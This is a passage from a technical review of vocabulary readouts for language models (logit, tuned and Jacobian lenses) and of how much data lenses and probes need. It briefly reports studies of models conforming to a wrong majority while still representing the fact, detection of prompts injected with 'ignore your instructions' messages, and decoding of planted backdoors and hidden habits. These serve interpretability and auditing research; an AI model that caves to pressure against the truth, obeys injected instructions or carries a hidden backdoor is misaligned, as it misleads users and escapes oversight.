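On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the bias persists until the very end of the network. A hypothetical lens that put fifteen sixteenths of its probability on tokens the model never produces, and distributed the rest correctly, would have a bias of 4 bits. For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, is 0.0068 bits. EleutherAI trained the Pythia family on the same data at many sizes. These two models agree almost exactly on how common each token should be, although one is 75 times larger, while logit lens readings from most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B differ much more from that model's own final output.

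A readout with high marginal bias must be bad, because the divergence is convex, so the average divergence between lens and model on individual predictions is at least as large as the bias. But a readout can have zero bias and still be bad, for example if it ignores the text and always returns the average token frequencies.

Belrose and colleagues also object on philosophical grounds to reading the logit lens's predictions from layer to layer as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. Rational beliefs don't move in a direction that one can predict beforehand. (If you knew that tomorrow you would think rain more likely, you should think so today.) The logit lens's outputs do move predictably, since the probabilities of tokens it underrates in the middle of the network must rise by the end. Part of any token's rise through the layers is therefore due to this bias shrinking.

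The tuned lens has much less bias than the logit lens, as expected from its training target. Gupta and colleagues found that, in the early layers, frequent words make up most of the tuned lens's top predictions but only a minority of the logit lens's.

### Why middle layers don't fit the unembedding

When Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, only removing the first noticeably changed the model's predictions. But the logit lens removes every layer above the one it reads, so at layer 12 of 32 it removes twenty layers at once.

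The layers that an untuned readout skips may add a vector whose average over all texts is far from zero. Training fits the final normalisation and W_U to vectors that include this average, so a vector without it may decode to nonsense. The tuned lens corrects this with b, a constant offset for each layer.

Outlier dimensions, the few numbers in the residual stream with enormous variance, cause a separate problem because they appear only at some layers. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the layers that follow. When the final normalisation rescales the vector, these outliers make all the other numbers smaller. Suppose a vector has 5,000 numbers of typical size 1, and two of them are changed to 500. The root-mean-square size rises from 1 to about 10, so after normalisation the other 4,998 numbers are a tenth of what they would have been. If the outliers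 are absent at the top of the network, W_U is adapted to vectors that were not shrunk this way.

Even with the outliers removed, the residual stream's covariance drifts gradually across layers. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix at each layer, which records how the residual stream's numbers vary together, and compared layers by the cosine similarity of these matrices. Layers that were further apart had less similar covariances. The final layer often differed sharply even from the layers just below it, which is a problem for a lens that treats every layer as if it were the final one. An offset can't correct this drift, so the tuned lens also needs its matrix A.

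To see whether the drift matters for decoding, they took the tuned lens fitted to one layer of Pythia-12B and used it on another:

`transfer penalty(ℓ→ℓ') = loss of layer ℓ's lens on layer ℓ' − its loss on layer ℓ`

The penalty was small between neighbouring layers. Lenses transferred worse between layers with less similar covariances, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and covariance similarity across all pairs. Distance between layers affects both quantities, so the correlation doesn't establish that covariance drift causes the penalty, but it is what one would expect if it did. The penalty was larger when moving a lens from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them than the reverse.

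The logit lens is an extreme case of transferring a tuned lens between layers. At the last layer, the identity map is already the perfect tuned lens, so using the logit lens at earlier layers amounts to applying the last layer's tuned lens throughout the network.

Transfer between closely related models works much better. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens's divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted to Vicuna. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference. The LLaMA lens was also far better than the logit lens, so the lack of a lens for a particular fine-tuned model is a weak reason to use an untuned readout.

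### What the choice of lens does to prediction depth

A lens can give the wrong layer numbers and still put examples in the right order, with easy ones settling early and hard ones late. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B. For every example in eleven multiple-choice tasks, they recorded the prediction depth under each lens. They also used 143 saved checkpoints to find the iteration learned, the point in training after which the model's top answer stopped changing. Baldock and colleagues had found that image classifiers need more layers for the examples they are slow to learn. If the same holds for language models, prediction depth and iteration learned should rise together.

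| Task | Correlation, tuned lens | Correlation, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. A researcher using the logit lens would report that the examples the model learns late are the ones it settles in the fewest layers. The tuned lens gives a strong correlation in the opposite direction for the same model and examples.

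Marginal bias could produce such a reversal, because a lens biased towards one answer makes that answer seem to emerge early and the other late. If the logit lens is biased towards "yes" in the middle of the network, and the "no" answers stabilised earlier in training, depth and learning time would be negatively correlated. This is a guess, but it would explain why the worst cases are two-way tasks, where a bias towards one answer can affect about half the examples.

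The logit lens is ahead on three of the eleven tasks, narrowly on WinoGrande and MNLI and clearly on RTE. These results show that fitting a readout need not improve every statistic computed from it, though they don't amount to a case for the logit lens. The correlation between learning time and depth is also an imperfect measure, because nobody knows its true value. On QNLI, the model's final accuracy is 53 percent with two options, so "learned" means little more than that the answer stopped changing.

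Belrose and colleagues found a similar result in the same paper when they tested how well each lens helped detect prompts known to have been tampered with. They added a message to the prompts of nine tasks telling Pythia-12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They then tried to detect the tampered prompts from the probabilities of the answer options at each layer, using an anomaly detector fitted only to normal prompts. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a tampered prompt as more anomalous than a normal one. With one of their two detectors, the tuned lens scored higher than the logit lens on seven tasks, the same on one, and lower on SciQ (0.64 versus 0.70). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the tuned lens scored 1.00 and the logit lens 0.61. A baseline that used a middle layer's activations without a lens did about as well as the tuned lens overall.

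Some findings about depth hold with both untuned and trained readouts. Using the logit lens, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt found that when a prompt contains wrongly answered examples, predictions from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final output. They couldn't test BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of those models with the tuned lens and found the same pattern. Accuracy peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance at the end.

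### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, reached a similar result independently, with a simpler fit. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, took the vectors at one random position in each, and used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix A that minimises

`Σ ‖A h_ℓ − h_final‖²`

The fit targets the final vector and does not use the model's output probabilities. The untuned baseline leaves h_ℓ unchanged, so it is a logit lens.

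On the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression's top token matched the model's 28 to 45 percent of the time in the early layers. Up to layer 44, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the untuned readout's. The untuned readout caught up only in the last few layers, because they are close to the output.

The difference was larger in BERT, which fills in masked words. In the first ten of its 24 layers, the untuned readout's top token was almost never among the model's ten most likely. The regression's hit rate in those layers ranged from 8 to 52 percent, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's top tokens counted as a hit. One test sentence says that a man had shoulder surgery in a masked month or year. At layer 12, the untuned readout's first guesses are "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the regression's are "2009" and "2008". The model's final answer is "september".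 A linear map can therefore recover from layer 12 that the missing word is a date, though it predicts a year instead of a month.

They also judged by hand whether the top five tokens at every layer fit the sentence grammatically, using 50 sentences. The tokens fit 85.4 percent of the time for the regression and 52.8 percent for the baseline. This is some evidence that the regression doesn't match the model more often just by guessing common words, but it doesn't rule this out, since common words are also often grammatical.

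Their regression was somewhat undertrained. Each row of A has 1,600 weights for GPT-2. By the exact least-squares formula for Gaussian inputs, fitting them on 9,000 examples gives a squared error about 22 percent (1,600/7,399) higher than that of the best possible map. A better-fitted map would probably have widened the gap.

### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-2, BERT and GPT-Neo can also be hard to read with an untuned lens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) fitted tuned lenses to Pythia-2.8B, Qwen-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B on 100 million tokens each. The prompts had one-word answers, such as the next day of the week or the country of a capital city. With the logit lens, accuracy on Gemma was zero through layer 15 of 26 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. With the tuned lens, answers emerged two to five layers earlier. Billa counts answers as having emerged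 once they rank first on at least 10 percent of prompts, because token biases in the unembedding can produce scores of 1 to 3 percent by themselves. At layer 22, accuracy on geography was 0.260 with the logit lens and 0.698 with the tuned lens.

A small neural network probe decoded answers from much earlier layers still. On the sequence prompts it passed 50 percent accuracy at layer 1, while the logit lens didn't reach 10 percent until layer 19. Billa attributes most of this gap to the model storing the answer in a nonlinear form. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned some of the answers from its labels. Billa trained it on the correct answers, and it scored 100 percent on geography, although the model itself gets only 60.1 percent of those capitals right. The probe's accuracy therefore can't show at which layer the model forms its own answer.

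On Qwen, the logit lens's accuracy collapsed at the last layer, to 0.002 on geography, and the tuned lens restored it to 0.576. Billa attributes the drop to a normalisation mismatch, but at the last layer the logit lens is by definition the model's own output, so no mismatch should be possible. The collapse suggests a measurement error, for example that the software had already normalised the last vector and the lens normalised it again. Gemma showed a similar drop that the tuned lens did not remove. Billa infers that Gemma's final layer has a different structure, but the same objection applies. It is easy to check whether a lens reproduces the model's output at the last layer.

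The logit lens was better than the tuned lens for choosing which layer to steer. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a chosen answer, and its effect depends heavily on the layer. On Gemma, the layer with the highest logit lens accuracy was the best one for steering, or practically as good, in four of five kinds of prompt. The tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography. For arithmetic, steering at the layer it indicated slightly lowered the probability of the target answer. Billa argues that the model decodes the added vector with its own unembedding and no learned correction, so the logit lens measures what steering relies on. This is roughly right near the top of the network, where the best layers were, because few later layers could transform the vector.

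There is less evidence about newer lenses. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication of Gurnee and colleagues' core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and summarizes their view as being that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both work, but the Jacobian lens is better. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, replaced the Jacobian lens with the R-Lens, a variant designed to read early layers more cleanly. The two lenses' scores across depth were strongly correlated, and results for the early layers did not improve. Both lenses are fitted, so their agreement is not evidence about untuned ones.

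### DoLa and Surrogate Fidelity

DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues designed to make models more factual, depends directly on what the logit lens shows in earlier layers. At each step it finds the earlier layer P whose logit lens distribution differs most from the final one, and scores each plausible token by

`log q_final(v) − log q_P(v)`

The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so the tokens that gain most between layer P and the final layer are more likely to be true. Chuang and colleagues reported improvements on the first Llama models.

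In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 for the original Llama 7B and from 0.23 to 0.26 for Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy did not change for Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, and it fell from 0.44 to 0.39 for Qwen 2 72B. On a second factuality test, only the original Llama gained more than a point. Tuning the method's settings made little difference.

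Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that knowledge builds up gradually. In their plots, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer, so earlier layers contain nothing useful to subtract. But those plots also come from the logit lens, which could show a sudden jump because it can't decode the layers before it.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, provide a partial check because they used tuned lenses on five models, including Llama 3 8B. The probability of the model's chosen option again rose abruptly, and at similar layers whether the choice was right or wrong. So the jump is probably not just a product of the untuned lens, which favours Da Silva and colleagues' explanation. However, the two studies aren't a controlled comparison. Kim and colleagues used other datasets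 and compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, whereas Da Silva and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Running DoLa itself with a tuned lens would be a more direct test.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) repeated their analysis with a different lens in *Surrogate Fidelity*, and their result held. They ask when an explanation of an open model also holds for a closed one. In one experiment, they deleted single sentences from BoolQ prompts and used the logit lens to measure how far each deletion shifted the odds of "true" against "false" at every layer. They then checked whether different models reacted to the same deletions. Among five Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, the squared correlation between models was below about 0.08 for the first 55 percent of the layers, rose sharply by 70 percent and ended near 0.40.

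A poor readout could produce a curve like that. On these models, the logit lens's distribution comes within 0.1 nats of the final output only in the last one to three layers. Chlenski and colleagues therefore fitted tuned lenses and repeated the analysis on 100 new prompts with 569 deletions. They saw no sign that the choice of lens mattered much. They call the check exploratory, and it used a single random seed and covered only some of the layers.

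Their measure is also unusually insensitive to errors in the lens. It compares only two tokens, so probability the lens wastes on other tokens has no effect. It uses the change after a deletion, so a constant offset largely cancels, and a correlation ignores differences of scale. Most effects of marginal bias on a readout therefore can't affect the result, although a rotation of the representation still could. The tuned lenses also began as copies of the logit lens, so they would agree with it if they were barely trained. The check is convincing only if the tuned lenses are shown to match the model's output much better than the logit lens does.

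Many depth studies still use the logit lens alone. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model several documents, one of which held the answer to a question, and counted the layers between the answer first ranking top and staying there. The count was highest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. Kongmanee acknowledges that an answer the logit lens misses may still be decodable from that layer. The comparison between positions, like the layer numbers, needs a second readout. It could be right even with wrong layer numbers if the lens has the same faults wherever the document is, but on QQP the logit lens got even the order of the examples wrong.

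## Experiments on how much data a vocabulary readout needs

Fitting a lens to each layer removes the logit lens's faults only if there is enough data for the fit. Belrose and colleagues train one such lens, the tuned lens, on 65 million tokens. Gurnee and colleagues report that another, the Jacobian lens, beats both the logit lens and the tuned lens on their tests when averaged over just ten prompts, or 1,280 tokens.

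### The tuned lens recipe

The tuned lens has a matrix A and an offset b for each layer, which together contain d × d + d weights, where d is the width of the residual stream. At a width of 4,096, that is about 16.8 million weights per layer. Belrose and colleagues start A at the identity and run 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Each step uses 262,144 tokens, so the run uses about 65.5 million. The learning rate starts at 1.0, or 0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last layer, and falls linearly over the run. They clip gradients to a norm of 1 and apply a weight decay of 0.001. They train on text from the validation set of the model's pretraining data where one is available. Training the lenses for a whole model takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

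The paper reports results for this budget only, with no sweep over steps or tokens and no convergence curve for each layer, so readers can't tell how far a given layer's lens is from its optimum. A flat loss at the end of the run wouldn't show that the lens had converged, because the falling learning rate flattens the curve either way.

The number of steps also stays the same as models grow. Training took 250 steps in both of two public logs, *pythia-160m-deduped* and *pythia-6.9b-deduped* (2023), although the smaller model has a width of 768 and the larger one 4,096. With the standard batch size, the smaller model's lens gets about 111 tokens per weight and the larger model's about 4. As a rough guide, the d/(2n) rule gives the larger lens an estimation error of 0.13 nats even with perfect optimisation. The real figure is probably lower, since the rule assumes one sampled answer per example,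 while the tuned lens learns from the model's full distribution at every position.

There is indirect evidence that vocabulary readouts end up undertrained. Belrose and colleagues trained a new unembedding for each layer, which needed more steps and larger batches than the tuned lens and still often predicted worse. Leaving normalisation aside, every tuned lens is equivalent to some new unembedding, with the matrix W_U A and a constant added to the scores. The best new unembedding therefore can't have a higher loss than the best tuned lens, so when a trained one does worse, training must have failed to find the best one. For BLOOM, with a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, a new unembedding would have about a billion weights per layer, 61 times as many as the tuned lens.

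The tuned lens may also be undertrained in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Without its offset, the lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens. They conclude that its advantage in these layers comes from the offset alone, and that it ignores its input. But a good affine map should be able to use the input even in the earliest layers, where the vector identifies the current token and so helps predict the next one. For example, after "of", "the" is far more likely than "is". A lens that doesn't use this information is probably much worse than the best affine map. Training that starts at the identity and stops too soon would produce this pattern, because the offset has only d weights and gets a similar gradient from every example, while the matrix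 has to learn something different for each direction.

Later users of the tuned lens have mostly kept the original amount of training data. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained lenses for three models of eight or nine billion parameters with the same 250 steps of 2^18 tokens, about 65 million tokens in total. They replaced the original optimiser with Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, so the same number of steps may leave the lens closer to its optimum or further from it. They trained on pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents. The documents would have to average more than 6,500 tokens each to supply that many tokens without repetition, so the run probably went over the same text several times. Billa used 100 million tokens per model, about 50% more.

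### An average has no optimiser

Computing a Jacobian lens involves no loss function and no starting point. For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues run the model forward once and then run one backward pass for each of the d numbers in the final vector. Each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer at once. They average the results over the positions in the prompt and then over prompts. If J_n is the average over n independent prompts and J is the average over all possible prompts, then

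`average squared error of J_n = (variance of J between prompts) / n`

Going from 10 prompts to 1,000 therefore cuts the typical error to a tenth. A Jacobian lens with too few prompts has random errors that don't bias it toward any particular readout, whereas a tuned lens that stops training early is still partly a logit lens.

Random errors can still make a concept seem to appear at a later layer than it does. Suppose the token "Mars" should rank third out of 100,000. Small errors in the tokens' scores can raise "Mars" by at most two places, but they can push any of the 99,997 lower-ranked tokens above it. Its rank is therefore too low on average, even though the scores are right on average.

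Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobians at individual positions and prompts sometimes have heavy tails, so a few very large ones can dominate the average and make it unstable. They tried medians and outlier filters, and the choice made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. Adding more prompts also can't make the lens describe any one prompt well. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it.

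The computing time depends on the number of backward passes. *Anthropic's J Lens a research engineer's analysis* gives 22.4 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 medium on a single L4 GPU, so 1,000 prompts take more than six hours. For Inkling, a much larger model with a width of 6,144, *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* lists 526 seconds per prompt on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Two such machines needed 18.6 hours for 250 prompts. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses 100 prompts and replaces the d backward passes with eight, each for a combination of the output numbers. This is much faster, but it adds noise beyond that from the choice of prompts.

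### The sweep from 1 to 1,000 prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compute their default lens by averaging over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. This is 128,000 tokens in total, 1/512 of the number used for the tuned lens. They varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000 on Sonnet 4.5. With ten sequences, the lens already scored higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved it modestly.

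They used two scores. The first measures how well a lens finds a known intermediate step. They wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's next word. For example, a prompt might describe Mars without naming it and ask for the planet's colour. A lens recovers the concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of recovered concepts against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

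For the second score, they remove the residual stream's component along the lens's direction for the concept and measure how much the model's output distribution changes. A larger change means the direction mattered more to the answer.

Neither score shows whether ten prompts are enough for claims about depth. The first score counts a concept found at any layer, so a noisy lens that finds "Mars" at layer 60 gets the same credit as a better lens that finds it at layer 45. Noise is likely to affect a concept's first appearance most, because there the lens only just ranks it high enough to count. A sweep over sample sizes that recorded the layer where each concept first appears would answer the question.

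A Jacobian lens can outscore the logit lens and the tuned lens before it has converged, while its readouts are still changing as prompts are added. The logit lens isn't fitted to data, and the tuned lens often skips the intermediate step.

### Sample sizes on other models

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) repeats the sweep on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, fitting a lens it calls L-Lens on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. It measures similarity between layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged overall. A single prompt was enough to show that early layers differ from late ones. At 100 prompts, the pattern of similarity between layers was already close to the one at 1,000.

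For Inkling, the 250 prompts were split into two halves of 125, each with its own lens. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* reports a median CKA of 0.997 between the two lenses at the same layer. This check takes little extra work for anyone who splits the job between machines, and the merged lens should be less noisy than either half.

High overall similarity doesn't guarantee correct layer numbers, however. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four failed attempts to reproduce a published lens. One mistake was capturing the vector entering each block instead of the one leaving it, so every lens belonged to the neighbouring layer. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published one, high enough for the difference to pass for sampling noise. The readouts looked sensible in every failed attempt, so only the comparison with the published lens exposed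 the errors, and using more prompts wouldn't have helped.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) includes the check most relevant to depth. It tests whether a model that gives in to a majority still represents the fact behind its first answer. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. Several scripted agents then insist on a wrong city, and nobody names the country. The score is the share of cases where the right country is among the lens's top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated country. On Llama 3.1 8B, refitting the lens on 100 sequences of Wikipedia text from WikiText changed the score at individual layers by only 0.01 to 0.05, compared with an average score of about 0.48 over the chosen layers when the model answered alone.

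A shift of that size hardly matters for a concept that the lens finds half the time, but it could matter for weak signals. Among Llama agents that had given in, the score was 0.034 with the public lens and 0.024 with the refitted one. Both scores support the conclusion that the signal is close to zero, but neither lens could identify the layer where it first appears.

### GPT-2

In an independent replication on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts not used in the fit. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other.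 The implementation seems sound. With J set to the identity, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched measured changes in the network to within a millionth.

The first fit used 30 sequences. A second fit on 150 gave essentially the same results, although it should have cut the random error by more than half, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain them. The choice of positions within each sequence mattered much more than the number of sequences. In early layers, the mean of the median ranks was 8,320 with every position included, 1,937 without the first 16 and 408 without the first 32.

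The first positions of a text are unusual in many models. Later positions attend to them heavily regardless of their content, and their vectors can be very large. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the reference code for the Jacobian lens skips 16 positions for this reason. Adding sequences doesn't dilute the problem, because each new one brings its own first positions, so the average converges more precisely on the wrong matrix. Gurnee and colleagues gained nothing meaningful on Sonnet 4.5 by leaving out the first several tokens, so including them can ruin the lens on one model even if it is harmless on another.

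Even the best version, at around 400, ranked the right token far lower than the logit lens did. GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, which may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the linear regression of Yom Din and colleagues beat the untuned readout at most layers of the largest GPT-2. So a matrix that improves on the identity exists for that model, at least for predicting the next token.

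A better explanation is that the Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues report the same weakness on Sonnet 4.5, where the lens matched the model's next-token distribution less closely than even the logit lens through most of the network. The main result on GPT-2 is therefore what we should expect from their paper. The replication also tested the five tokens after the next position, which should suit the Jacobian lens better, but the lens did worse there too, by about 8 to 9 nats at layer 9 of the small model. That is evidence against the lens on GPT-2, though predicting the next few words is still a poor test of whether it can read an unstated intermediate step. Nobody in this exchange tried GPT-2 on the test where the lens did well, which uses known intermediate steps.

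A lens can also improve its rank scores by favouring common tokens. In both lenses, GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant to each token's score, and this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it made both lenses much less accurate. At the lowest layer, the logit lens's median rank went from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. Much of the logit lens's apparent success in early layers therefore came from favouring common tokens. The Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer, so token frequency doesn't explain why it ranks behind the logit lens. Its median rank of 40,992 is also worse than chance, since random scores would give about 25,000 in a vocabulary of 50,257. Sampling noise wouldn't cause this, so something systematic must be pushing the right token down.

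Another test in the replication shows that a rank score can be badly misleading. When only the largest 1 percent of entries in J were kept, the Jacobian lens had the best rank score at seven of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version had only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

Results on newer models are more favourable to the Jacobian lens, but they depend on how the lenses are scored. On Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou found a clear advantage for the Jacobian lens when they counted how often the right concept reached the top 100. That advantage disappeared when they compared the concept's rank directly with the control's, without a cutoff. By this second measure, the logit lens was slightly ahead on Gemma 4, while the Jacobian lens kept its advantage on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. A cutoff at rank 100 can turn a small difference between two lenses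 into a large one, and emergence layers are defined by the same kind of cutoff.

### A lens from another model

The text used for fitting seems to matter less than the model. Ni and Zou compared Qwen3.5-4B lenses fitted on dialogue, mixed text and 100 WikiText sequences, and the scores differed by about 0.02 or less. Gurnee and colleagues also saw no meaningful gain from restricting the kinds of text in their corpus.

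The public Jacobian lens for Gemma 4 came from the base model, so Ni and Zou fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model they were studying. Among agents that had given in, the score was 0.237 with the new lens and 0.105 with the old one. The new lens used only 100 sequences, so extra data probably doesn't explain the difference. Someone with only the public lens would have missed more than half of the signal and might have concluded that the model largely drops the fact when it gives in.

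This result is worse than that of Belrose and colleagues, who lost little when they moved a tuned lens from LLaMA to Vicuna. But Belrose and colleagues averaged the divergence over whole distributions, whereas Ni and Zou checked whether one concept passed a cutoff. A modest loss of accuracy can push many concepts out of the top 100 while barely changing the average.

Petrowitsch and colleagues look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, by decoding the differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. They always decode with the base model's lens. A suspect model can't influence this lens, and an auditor checking many fine-tuned versions of the same base has to fit it only once. They also try the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations and then weights the clusters using prompts with known intermediate steps.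 It used only 64 prompts, against 300 for their Jacobian lens, yet when decoding weight differences it ranked the backdoor's words higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 of 12 settings. The averaging method can evidently matter more than the number of prompts, although the J++-lens also had the benefit of labelled examples.

Reusing a lens is riskier when the aim is to compare fine-tuned models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same odd habits into small models by several methods and measured how easily interpretability tools revealed them. For each model, they combined a Jacobian lens from its ancestor with the fine-tuned model's own unembedding. If one training method moves a model further from its ancestor than another does, the lens will fit that model less well, and its habit will look better hidden than it is. Models trained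 by methods that blended the habit into ordinary training were often harder to read with other tools too, including some that need no fitted lens, so a poor fit is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences, though it could affect their size.

Four of the nine works in the table describe their own check on the amount of data. *U-Space* uses public lenses and cites the ten-prompt result, which Gurnee and colleagues obtained on a different model. A dash means the description of the lens mentions no such check or reuse.

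| Work | Lens and fitting data | Check on the amount of data | Reuse on another version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Jacobian; 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens | Sweep from 1 to 1,000 | – |
| *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* | L-Lens; 1,000 prompts | Sweep from 1 to 1,000, compared by CKA | – |
| *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* | Jacobian; 250 WikiText prompts | Two halves, compared by CKA | – |
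| Ni and Zou | Jacobian; 100 WikiText sequences for Gemma, public lenses for the others | Refits on Llama and Qwen | Base model's lens as a second readout for Gemma |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Jacobian, 300 WikiText passages of 128 tokens; J++, 64 WikiText prompts | – | Base model's lenses on fine-tuned models |
| *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* | Jacobian; 100 WikiText chunks of 110 words, eight backward passes each | – | – |
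| Szablewski and colleagues | Jacobian; WikiText | – | Ancestor's lens on fine-tuned models |
| *U-Space* | Public lenses fitted on WikiText | Cites the ten-prompt result | – |
| Hong and colleagues | Tuned; about 65 million tokens from pile-10k | – | – |

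## Experiments on how many labels a probe needs

Labelled examples cost money, so most linear probes train on far less data than a tuned lens, which needs no labels. Two teams comparing the same layers, one with 200 labels and the other with 200,000, can therefore reach different conclusions, even if both train every probe to convergence.

### Learning curves that cross

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels it was trained on. If the curves for two representations cross, which representation is better depends on how many labels the researcher has.

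Their theoretical example uses strings of random bits, where the label is whether a hidden subset of the bits adds up to an odd or an even number. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that usually equals the label. If the string has 100 bits and the single bit is right 90 percent of the time, predictions from the single bit start at 90 percent accuracy and never improve. With 90 labeled raw strings, even a learner that knows the labels depend on a hidden subset in this way does barely better than chance, because many subsets still fit the examples. With 110, it almost always finds the right subset and makes no more mistakes.

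The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs, the raw pixels, and the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input) trained on digits.

| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels |
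|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder code | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder's code falls from first place to last. Raw pixels start with more than twice its loss and end below it.

Another of their experiments compares the three layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that label parts of speech. With 461 labels, the losses at layers 0, 1 and 2 were 0.75, 0.74 and 0.87. With 474,838 labels, they were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09. Layer 1 has the lowest loss both times, but layer 2 goes from worse than layer 0 to better.

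Scoring the layers by description length, which adds up the probe's loss on each new example as the training set grows, does change which layer is best. By that measure, layer 0 is best at 461 labels and layer 1 is best at 474,838. The two layers have almost the same loss at 461 labels, so layer 0 must have had the lower loss over much of the range below that.

Whitney and colleagues recommend choosing a target loss ε and reporting how many labels the probe needs to reach it:

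`ε sample complexity = smallest n for which the expected loss with n labels is at most ε`

To reach a target loss of 0.1, a probe needs about 238,000 labels on ELMo's layer 1, about 475,000 on layer 2, and more than the dataset has on layer 0. Someone with only 461 labels would get "more than 461" for all three layers and know that the data can't rank them. The order can still depend on the target. At 0.7, the autoencoder's code needs about 60 labels, fewer than the photograph network, but at 0.1 the photograph network needs far fewer. However, a researcher can give reasons for choosing a target loss, whereas the budget often determines the number of labels.

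Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to work out in advance how many examples a comparison needs. Probing datasets at the time ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Their method starts with a small pilot study and takes half the difference in accuracy between the two set-ups. If each probe's accuracy stays within that margin of the best its family can do, the order can't flip. They get the number of training examples n from a textbook bound for a family of |F| possible probes, which holds except with probability δ:

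`margin = sqrt(2 log(2|F|/δ) / n)`

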